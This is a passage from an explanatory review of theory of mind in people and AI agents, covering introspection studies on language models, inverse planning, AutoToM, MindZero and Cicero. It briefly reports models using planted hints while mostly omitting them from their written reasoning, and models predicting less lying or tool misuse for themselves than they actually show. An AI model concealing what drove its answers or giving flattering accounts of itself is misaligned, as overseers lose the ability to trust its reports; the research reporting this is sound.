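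One of Nowaczyk's examples is an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent's language model generates a hypothesis that fast charging in hot weather may have caused it. The model also generates a plan to fetch detailed temperature data, run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is high. Separate software checks each step and halts the process if a check fails. The program around the model determines whether the agent commits to the proposed beliefs and plans, and when it revises them.

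Other designers leave more to the model. Agiollo and Omicini criticise a trend towards treating beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary concepts. An agent that keeps everything in one long text could note that a corridor is closed and still plan to go through it, with no separate step to catch the conflict. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, propose a formal vocabulary for recording an agent's mental states. A person or program could then look up which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention serves, and when the agent held each.

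Such records are useful, but a language model that reads its own notes gets only the information any other reader could get from them. The notes may also be incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

### Do people know their own minds directly?

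People seem to know what they think directly. Philosophers call this privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that is not available to anyone else. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

Young children often make mistakes about their own recent beliefs. In 1988 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington gave three- to five-year-olds an early version of the crayon-box task, with pencils in a sweet box. When asked what they had thought was inside before they saw the pencils, many three-year-olds said pencils. The older children were much more likely to remember their mistake. The younger ones correctly recalled what had been in a toy house before the experimenter swapped its contents, so they could answer questions about the past.

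Gopnik later argued that people work out their own beliefs with the same theory they use for other people's. In her view, the process feels direct only because they are so practised at it, much as a chess expert seems simply to see that a king is in danger. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues similarly in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people use a single system to read both other people's minds and their own. They have more evidence about themselves, including inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it.

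Carruthers draws on research in which people confidently give false explanations of what they did. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by its quality rather than its position.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argue instead for a separate monitoring mechanism, which takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the further belief "I believe it is raining". This mechanism needs no theory of how minds work. Alex Byrne proposes that a person finds out whether she believes it is raining by considering whether it is raining. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) groups Byrne's account with Carruthers's because in both, people learn about their own beliefs indirectly.

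The evidence for interpretation is strongest for past beliefs and for the causes of behaviour. A child who could perfectly monitor her present beliefs could still forget what she thought a minute ago. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair of stockings, but they probably knew which pair they preferred. Sobel found that young three-year-olds did slightly better on questions about themselves, which is some evidence against the view that they use exactly the same method for their own beliefs and other people's.

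### Can language models predict their own behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a language model has privileged access to facts about itself by training a second model on the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as "what would be the second character of your response?" They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model knows about itself only from the training examples, the second should predict the first's behavior as well as the first does.

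Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. On unfamiliar tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

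Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the answer's second character. This resembles Gordon's account of how people understand others, except that the model simulates itself. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on longer responses, such as predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change their own answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

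Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models' stated judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two small models were no better than outsiders at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers.

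In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure, lie or misuse tools in various situations, then compared these predictions with the models' actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and one other frontier model each count twice among the 12 because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about which situations were riskier, and 0 would mean none. The models scored 0.04 when given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions.

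The same questions about "capable AI agents in general" produced a score of 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves scored higher still, at 0.35. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of AI assistants and apply it to themselves, much as Gopnik thinks people apply a general theory of minds to themselves. This need not contradict Binder and colleagues' findings. A model might be able to simulate one word of its own output but have to rely on general knowledge to predict what it will do in a long task. Binder and colleagues also trained their models to predict their own behavior, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's main results come from models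 without that training.

### Can language models detect changes in their internal states?

A more direct method is to alter a model's internal state and test whether it can report the change. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first reporting the experiments in 2025. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

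With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have written "bread", noticed that this was odd, and inferred the injection from its own words. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 sometimes added that the thought felt intrusive or overly intense, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

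Researchers have since found the same ability in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that at one strength of injection, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. Disabling the internal pattern behind its refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised another model's probability of reporting it only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but different prompts greatly improved detection. A model that denies noticing an injection may therefore still have some information about it.

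Singh and colleagues object that a model might detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its internal activity. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. The models still could not reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought when given both as options.

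Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which one. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. The models did worse than chance when the injected pattern was random, so the size of the disturbance can't explain their success.

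Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if it is a kind of anomaly detection. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent its own state as a state. Locating an injected change doesn't establish that the model does this, since a burglar alarm can show which of ten doors is open without representing anything about itself.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, it tended to say the word was intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text, which is some evidence that the model can check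 what it was about to say. However, an inclination to say one word is much less than an intention in Bratman's sense, which would also have to guide the model's later planning.

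## How does an agent infer what another agent believes and wants?

An observer can infer what someone believes and wants from what he does, what he says and what he could see. Grace predicted that Harold would walk to the north parking lot because she knew what he wanted and where he had last seen the food truck. If she had seen only that he was walking north, she could have reasoned backward to the beliefs and desires that would explain it.

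Inverse planning turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The observer starts with a model of how an agent plans and uses it to compare possible beliefs and goals by how well they explain the agent's actions.

### How inverse planning works

Researchers often model the observed agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. Each action changes the state of the world with some probability. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Some outcomes add to the agent's reward, and the effort of actions such as walking subtracts from it. Because the agent cannot see the whole state, it keeps a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it with each new observation. It then looks for the actions that should bring the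 most total reward given its beliefs.

A perfect planner would always take the best action available. An observer who assumed this would have to reject a correct explanation as soon as the agent made one careless move, so researchers assume that the agent is only approximately rational:

P(action | beliefs, goals) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The value of an action is the reward the agent expects from it, minus the cost, given its beliefs and goals. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random. If one of two options is worth 2 points more than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 2.5. Such an agent often makes small mistakes but seldom makes large ones.

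The observer then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives:

P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer considered those beliefs and goals before seeing the agent act. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the actions would be if the agent had those beliefs and goals. The planning model supplies the likelihood. The observer multiplies the two for every combination of beliefs and goals, then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

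### A student looks for lunch

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) asked people to interpret scenes like this one. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two places to park. He can see the Korean truck in the near lot, but a building hides the far lot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

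The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation. The observer starts with no idea which food the student likes best.

| Favourite | Prior | Likelihood of walking past the Korean truck | Likelihood of turning back from the Lebanese truck | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.106 |
| Lebanese | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| Mexican | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.847 |

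If Korean food were his favourite, he would probably have stopped at the first truck. Walking past it makes sense if he wanted Lebanese or Mexican food and hoped to find it in the far lot, so each now has a probability of 0.47. When he turns back, Lebanese becomes very unlikely because he has just walked away from it. The posterior probability of Mexican rises to about 0.85, although the Mexican truck never appears in the scene.

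The result depends on how rational the observer assumes the student is. If each step is a choice between two options, doubling β without changing the values raises the posterior for Mexican food to 0.98, and halving β lowers it to 0.62. At β = 0, the observer treats the student's steps as random and learns nothing from them.

The student's walk is also evidence of what he believed. Someone who wants Mexican food has a reason to pass the Korean truck only if he thinks the Mexican truck might be round the corner. So each hypothesis in the full calculation combines a desire with an initial belief. Baker and colleagues break the likelihood into steps, in the order of events: what the student could see from where he stood, how this changed his beliefs, and what he would do given his new beliefs and his desires.

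An observer can learn about the world in the same way, because what the student saw depends on what was there. If the student goes round the building and does not come back, an observer who cannot see the far lot can infer that a truck is parked there and that the student prefers it to the Korean truck.

### Do people's judgements fit the model?

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants from MIT short animations of an agent moving around a simple map. The animations differed in the positions of the buildings and trucks, the agent's starting point and its path. Participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and how strongly it had believed at the start that the far lot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

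In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid the locations of the food carts from the participants, 176 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of an agent's path past three spots where carts could be, and had to judge which cart was where. They knew which carts the agent preferred and that its two favourites might be closed. In one picture, the agent could see the north spot from the start, went far enough to see the west spot, and then returned to the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that its second-favourite cart was in the north and its favourite was in the west but closed.

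Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumed that the agent always knew where everything was, and the second assumed that walking took no effort. The third did not model the agent's mind, but used cues such as whether the agent was moving towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

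| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model in which the agent knows everything cannot represent a false belief, so it could not predict the belief ratings. The model in which walking takes no effort also failed, because a detour is then no sign that the student hoped to find something at the end of it.

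The movement cues predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, so the belief ratings alone are weak evidence that people use a model of a mind. The cues did much worse on the other two judgements, even though Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to them in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model's score for desires slightly overstates how well it predicts them, because most of the agreement came from differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far lot first. Within a type, people's ratings of desire hardly varied, and the model did not predict the small differences that remained.

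Baker and colleagues do not claim that people carry out this calculation step by step. Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, and people may take shortcuts, such as guessing a desire first and then looking for a belief that fits it. They also left out five of their original 78 scenes because the agent's behaviour did not fit any rational plan, so their results do not cover how people interpret such behaviour.

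They chose the value of β that best fitted the participants' ratings, which makes it easier for a model to match those ratings. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) tested a later inverse-planning model more strictly, using the same parameters in all four experiments and fitting none of them to human behaviour. That model also reduces computation by dropping any explanation whose probability falls below 0.1.

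Inverse planning applies to other situations once somebody specifies the options and what makes them attractive. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who hopes to meet Ali at a bar. Ali prefers good bars near his office, and chooses each one with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance). If Zoe finds him at a particular bar, she can infer that he probably works nearby, and use this to guess where he will go the next day. The paper proposes that the programming language it uses for such examples is itself a model of people's general theory of mind, while each program models one situation.

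### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers use a closely related method to find out what people want. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with observed behaviour and infers which rewards would explain it. For example, it is hard to write down how a driver should trade speed against safety and comfort, but an engineer can record good drivers and look for a trade-off that would make their driving sensible.

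Inverse reinforcement learning has long been connected with psychology. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people infer mental states, and its keywords include inverse reinforcement learning. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is nearly the formula for a single action, applied to the whole path.

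Inverse reinforcement learning usually recovers only an agent's rewards and assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. Like the model that failed to predict people's ratings of belief, it therefore can't account for an agent that is mistaken or uncertain about the world. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) credits research on the links between the two methods with clarifying when an observer can identify an agent's mental states from its behaviour.

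### Why behaviour alone cannot identify goals

Suppose the student goes straight to the Korean truck. He may like Korean food best, or he may prefer Mexican food but think the Mexican truck is not on campus today. Baker and colleagues found that people drew weaker conclusions from scenes like this than from scenes where the agent checked the far lot. More observations can often distinguish between such explanations. If the student passes the Mexican truck on another day and still buys Korean food, the second explanation becomes much less likely.

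Other ambiguities remain however long the observer watches. In the formula for an approximately rational agent, β multiplies the value of each action. Doubling every value and halving β therefore leaves the predicted behavior unchanged, so a careless student with strong preferences can behave exactly like a careful one with weak preferences.

The problem is worse if β can be negative, which means that the agent tends to choose what it likes least. Suppose one student values Korean food at 3 and Lebanese food at 1, with β = 1, and another values them at −3 and −1, with β = −1. Both choose Korean food 88% of the time. If all their other values are reversed in the same way, they will behave identically in every situation, so an observer couldn't tell from any recording of their lunches that the first student enjoys his food and the second does not.

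Nobody would take the second student seriously, because we assume that people tend to choose what they like. An observer needs some such assumption to infer goals from behaviour, and must get it from something other than that behaviour, such as its own experience of making choices. What the agent says about his goals can help, but interpreting it also requires assumptions, since a person who always chose what he liked least might also say the opposite of what he meant.

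### When a bias looks like a preference

If the observer assumes the wrong kind of rationality, it will infer the wrong goals. The man in the earlier example turns his thermostat to 85 °F because he thinks it works like a valve. An observer who assumes he understands the thermostat will conclude that he likes his house at 85 °F. A heating system that learned his preferences this way would overheat the house every evening, and would assign a higher probability to that preference each time he turned the dial to 85.

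Biases in how people plan cause similar errors. Suppose a man has to fill in a form by Thursday night or pay a fine the following week. Say filling in the form is worth 4 points of unpleasantness and the fine is worth 6, but he gives anything that isn't immediate half its proper weight. On Monday, neither is immediate, so he compares 2 with 3 and plans to fill in the form on Thursday. On Thursday, the form is immediate but the fine isn't, so he compares 4 with 3 and doesn't fill it in.

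An observer who assumes the person weighs the present and the future equally will conclude that avoiding the fine is worth less than 4 points to him. An assistant that relied on this conclusion might stop reminding him about forms, even though on Monday he would have welcomed a reminder.

The observer can avoid the mistake by building the bias into its model of how he plans. Monday's plan is then useful evidence, because it conflicts with what he did on Thursday. But another observer could explain the same week by assuming that his preferences changed on Wednesday night. His behaviour fits both explanations, so to decide that Thursday's choice was a lapse, an observer has to judge which of his choices reflects what he really wants.

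Baker and colleagues suspect that people make this kind of mistake themselves. People may well walk towards food efficiently, because the skill is ancient, and be right to expect the same of others. They may then also expect rational behaviour in areas where people plan badly. This could explain why psychologists' demonstrations of irrational choices are so surprising. It also means that an inverse-planning model could predict observers' judgements accurately even when the observers are wrong about the agent.

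### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In the food-truck experiment, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and desires the model would consider, but no such list exists outside the laboratory. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), model-based methods explain how behaviour constrains competing hypotheses once someone has specified the relevant variables, the dependencies between them and the scores for each piece of evidence. Several recent methods use a large language model to specify these.

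*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process for written stories and questions about them. The language model picks out the events, proposes a few possible values for each hidden belief or goal, and estimates how likely each step is, such as a person taking a certain action given a certain belief. The program discards implausible hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to combine the remaining estimates.

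The program starts with as few variables as possible and considers only the latest event. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as the person's goal, or goes back to an earlier event. It penalizes a model for each extra variable, so it adds one only if the reduction in uncertainty justifies the extra computation.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. From these variables, the program cannot determine whether she saw the damage, so it gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds her goal and her action to the model. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged,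 so Kavya's action is evidence that she does not know about the damage.

On five sets of test questions, AutoToM answered 80.9% correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. A version in which people specified the variables by hand scored 82.7%, so automating that step lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. AutoToM still made mistakes when the language model generated irrelevant hypotheses, misestimated the likelihoods of similar ones, or left out a relevant variable. The final version of *AutoToM* also outperformed large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

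AutoToM's advantage over language models alone has shrunk on at least one of those tests as the models have improved. In this test, a model must infer what a person searching for an object in a house believes or wants. GPT-4o scored 44% alone and 75.5% with AutoToM. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the same test GPT-5.2 scored 65% alone, 73.5% when it reasoned step by step first, and 76.5% with AutoToM. Gemini 3 Flash gained more from AutoToM, rising from 67.2% to 80.2%.

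Another set of questions was about an agent carrying coloured blocks around a grid, where guessing would give 50%. AutoToM raised GPT-5.2's score from 50.7% to 57.3% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 68% to 47%. This may be partly because AutoToM cannot process images and had to work from a written description of the grid.

AutoToM is also slow because it calls the language model many times for each question. MindZero moves most of this work into training. A small language model takes an agent's behavior as input and proposes several possible goals, each with a probability. It is rewarded if the goals it rates as probable would have made the agent's actions likely, so training doesn't require labels for the agent's actual goals. In the household test, MindZero raised one small model's score from 34.8% to 77.8%, slightly above GPT-5.2's score with AutoToM. With another small model, it needed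 less than a tenth of AutoToM's computation.

This training ran into a version of the identifiability problem. A model could score highly for explaining the agent's actions by inferring that the agent wanted every object in the house, since almost any action would serve that goal. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues had a second language model judge how plausible each goal was. They also rewarded the model for spreading its probabilities over several goals, because otherwise it tended to settle on one too early.

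The household agents in MindZero's training were computer programs that planned their actions, so real people might have been harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested MindZero with 12 university students doing chores in a simulated apartment. A helper program that acted on MindZero's guesses sped the students up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% when it used guesses from the same language model before training. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as MindZero, with a speedup of 23.4%.

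*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* trains a model that is not a language model to estimate separate probabilities for an agent's beliefs and desires directly from records of its movement. Ordinary neural networks trained on behaviour may encode the two together, which makes it hard to tell whether the network has attributed a mistaken belief or an unusual desire to the agent.

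Many of the standard tests may not require probabilities. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) uses a program to track what each character could observe at each point in a story. Under its rules, for example, only changes a character observes can update her beliefs, and a message affects only its recipients. The program then rejects any answer that would require a character to know something she couldn't have known or to act against her goals and beliefs.

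With Claude Opus, this method scored 95.9% on the same five benchmarks, 13.5 points more than AutoToM. It raised GPT-5.4 from 72.6% to 95.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 45.9% to 95%. Since such different models reached nearly the same score, their high scores probably came mostly from the rules. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that the stories in these benchmarks are typically generated by a procedure, which would make the stories unusually well suited to fixed rules. Rules are harder to write for the student who has walked past the Korean truck but not yet reached the corner, because at that point two favourites are equally likely and a third is still possible.

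## How does an agent plan with a model of another mind?

Once an observer has worked out what someone believes and wants, she can predict what he will do or act to change it. Psychologists have mostly studied prediction. Ho and colleagues think this focus is too narrow, because people also use theory of mind to plan, by working out which of another person's beliefs or desires to change, and how, so that he will act or feel differently.

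Grace expects Harold to look for the Lebanese food truck in the north parking lot, though she knows it has moved to the south lot. If she wants him to enjoy his lunch, she has to go beyond predicting his disappointment and choose something to say or do.

### The south door and the south window

Suppose Harold uses the south door of the office only when the truck is in the south lot. Anyone who sees him leave by that door can safely predict that he is going to the south lot. But Grace could not get him to the south lot today by urging him to use the south door. He would go out by that door, turn round and walk to the north lot, because he still believes that the truck is there.

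She would do better to tell him to look out of the south window, where he can see the truck. This corrects his belief. He already wants Lebanese food, so he will now go south.

Harold's use of the south door predicts that he will go south but does not cause him to. The probability that he goes south *given that he uses the south door* is close to 1, but the probability that he goes south *if Grace makes him use it* is close to 0. To choose an action, Grace needs the second probability, which has to come from a causal model, one that specifies how changing one thing would affect another. The window works because it changes what Harold sees, and so what he believes and does.

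An agent can also use a causal model to find a plan that nobody has tried before. In another version of the story, Grace wants Harold to find the Lebanese food truck without their officemate Luke learning where it is. She tells them both that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, a plan that past experience was unlikely to suggest. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes there and finds the truck.

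Ho and colleagues contrast the causal model with two simpler mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What Grace has learned | Can she predict Harold with it? | Can she choose an action with it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal model | How his perceptions, beliefs and desires produce his actions | Yes | Yes, including in new situations |
| Statistical predictor | What he usually does after a given sign | Yes, in familiar situations | No, because a sign may not be a cause |
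| Habit | Which of her own actions have been rewarded | No | Yes, in familiar situations |

A person can influence someone else out of habit, without any model of his mind. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she likes to see him smile, she may start using it more often without wondering why it pleases him. Similarly, if she had to direct him to the truck every day, she would soon do it without planning. But acting from habit involves no prediction of what will happen next, so Grace might keep pointing to the south window after the truck had moved back to the north lot.

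The door example shows that Grace needs a causal model, but not necessarily one of Harold's mind. She might have found by trial and error that he walks to any truck she points out through a window. That causal rule about his behaviour would be enough to get him to the south lot, but it would not have suggested the T-shirts. The case for modelling a mind therefore rests on how it helps with new goals and obstacles, since Ho and colleagues accept that habits and statistical predictions are enough for much of everyday life.

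### Why planning is harder than predicting

Grace can predict Harold's behaviour by starting from what he believes and wants and running her model of him forward once. To plan, she has to search many possible actions for one that leads him to do something he probably would not have done otherwise. She could email him, show him a photograph, pay him to walk south, or claim that there is a gorilla in the lot. She has to remember the promising options while she compares them.

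She can reduce the work by leaving out detail. "Harold wants Lebanese food" doesn't specify how strongly he wants it or which dish he has in mind, but she can still use it to predict that giving him pizza first, or saying that the truck's food is poisoned, would have the same effect on where he goes. She can also divide the problem into parts, and first look for ways to change his belief without changing his desire. When she remembers Luke, she should reject every plan that involves announcing the truck's location, instead of considering slightly different announcements.

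Ho and colleagues find the same kind of planning in teaching, comforting people and making a good impression. Someone who only wants to avoid the penalty squares on a grid may move differently from someone who wants to show a learner where they are. If Harold asks Grace whether she likes Lebanese food and she doesn't, she might call it "not bad", to avoid both lying and hurting his feelings. People also plan changes to their own minds, for example by setting a reminder for something they expect to forget.

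### Calculating the best action

An agent that plans this way chooses the action with the highest expected value. If *m* is the other person's present mental state, *m′* is his mental state after the agent's action *a*, and *b* is what he then does, the expected value is:

EV(a) = Σ P(m) × P(m′ | m, a) × P(b | m′) × U(a, b)

The Σ means the agent adds up the results for every combination of *m*, *m′* and *b*. P(m) is the probability the agent assigns to each present mental state, and it can estimate this by inverse planning. The next two terms are the probability that the action produces a given new mental state and the probability that this state leads to a given behaviour. U is how much the agent values the outcome, minus the cost of its action.

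Suppose Grace is sure that Harold wants Lebanese food and that he wrongly thinks the truck is in the north lot. Getting him to the truck is worth 10 points to her. If she points to the window, there is an 80% chance that he looks out and sees the truck, so pointing is worth 8 points. Urging him through the south door doesn't change his belief, so it is worth 0.

Grace may also be unsure what Harold wants. Suppose she thinks he wants Lebanese food with probability 0.7 and Mexican food with probability 0.3, and she can direct him to either truck. The right truck is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. If she guesses Lebanese, she can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If she asks first, she can send him to the right truck whatever he answers. If asking subtracts 1 point, she gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, so she should ask.

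She should stop asking once she is more than 90% sure, because a guess is then worth more than 9 points. If Harold often says one thing and then wants another, asking is better than guessing only if his answer is right more than 80% of the time. If the Lebanese truck were the only one on campus, asking would waste a point, since she would send him there anyway.

Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, define the value of information about a mind as the difference in expected value between the best action an agent could choose with that information and the best it could choose from the physical situation alone. A robot gains nothing from such information while it grasps a cup, but it may gain a lot when it decides whether to hand the cup to someone, because the person could find the gesture helpful, intrusive or rude.

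### Do people know which mental state to change?

If people think of actions as caused by a belief and a desire together, they should try to make sure both are present when they want someone to act, but remove only one when they want to stop an action. To get Anne to go to the post office, someone has to make sure that she believes it is open and that she has something to send. To keep her at home when she is about to go, it is enough to tell her that the post office is closed or to mail the parcel for her.

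Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, tested whether people recognise this asymmetry. They showed adults and children animated stories about animals and snacks. In one, a monkey liked grapes but loved bananas. When the goal was to get the monkey to a chair, the bananas started in a basket somewhere else. Putting grapes on the chair would let the monkey know there was food there, and taking the bananas away would make it want the grapes. When the goal was to get the monkey off the chair, the grapes started on the chair. Taking them away would change the monkey's belief, and putting bananas in the basket would change what it wanted.

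Participants chose between two advisers. Bert always said that both things had to be done, and Ernie always said that one was enough. The table shows how often each group agreed with Bert.

| Group | To make the animal go to the chair | To make it leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% |
| 42 children aged 8 to 10 | 94% | 63% |
| 42 children aged 5 to 7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children showed the predicted asymmetry, but the younger children did not. This is surprising, since most children pass false belief tasks by five. Wu and colleagues suspected that the younger children found it too hard to compare two plans, so they asked another 42 children of the same age only to predict whether a single plan would work. These children correctly expected one change to be more likely to stop an action than to start one, but they did not expect two changes to be more likely than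 one to start an action. Wu and colleagues suggest that children of this age struggle to imagine a belief and a desire changing at the same time.

Adults still chose to make both changes about half the time when one would have been enough. This was reasonable, because the second change carried no penalty and might have helped. They were also less confident in changing the belief than in changing the desire. They agreed with Bert 64% of the time when Ernie proposed only to take the grapes away, and 42% of the time when he proposed only to put out bananas. The bananas give the monkey somewhere else to go, while removing the grapes gives it no particular reason to get off the chair.

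The experiment also has a weakness as a test of theory of mind. The researchers changed the animals' beliefs by moving the food, so the beliefs always matched the facts. A participant could have given the right answers by assuming that a monkey goes to the best food available, without considering its beliefs. A version in which the monkey failed to notice that the grapes had gone would rule this out. Outside the laboratory, people more often change minds by talking, and other researchers have studied this in persuasion experiments with people and language models.

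### Early AI systems: Cicero and Hypothetical Minds

Programs had long been able to plan against opponents in games without negotiation, such as chess. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players make private agreements and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their word. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that could play the game about as well as strong human players.

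Cicero predicted what the other players would do, chose its own best response, and wrote messages to match its plan. A program trained only to imitate people can pick up misleading correlations between what players say and what they do, which is the same fault that would make Grace recommend the south door. Cicero therefore also considered what each player had to gain:

P(move) ∝ P(a person would make this move after this conversation) × exp(value of the move / λ)

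This is close to the formula for an approximately rational agent, with 1/λ in place of β and an extra term for how people usually play. A larger λ makes the prediction depend more on what people usually do and less on the player's interests. If England promised to withdraw its fleet, Cicero assigned a higher probability to a withdrawal, but it would still reject a plan that left it too exposed if England broke the promise.

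Before sending a message, Cicero also predicted how the players would respond, and it discarded the message if sending it would make Cicero's plan less valuable. In a test, experts preferred the messages it kept to the ones it discarded 62% of the time.

In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. These scores are for the whole system, so they do not show how much its predictions of other players contributed. Its model of those players consisted only of probabilities for their moves, with no separate record of what they believed or wanted. Cicero also did not consider how a message might affect a player's trust in it later in the game.

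*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses a language model to write hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "he always plays rock", and to predict the player's next move from each one. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent then moves its rating of the hypothesis 30% of the way towards the new score, and bases its plans on the hypothesis once the rating reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which bring its rating to 0.76. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23, so the rating responds quickly if the player changes strategy.

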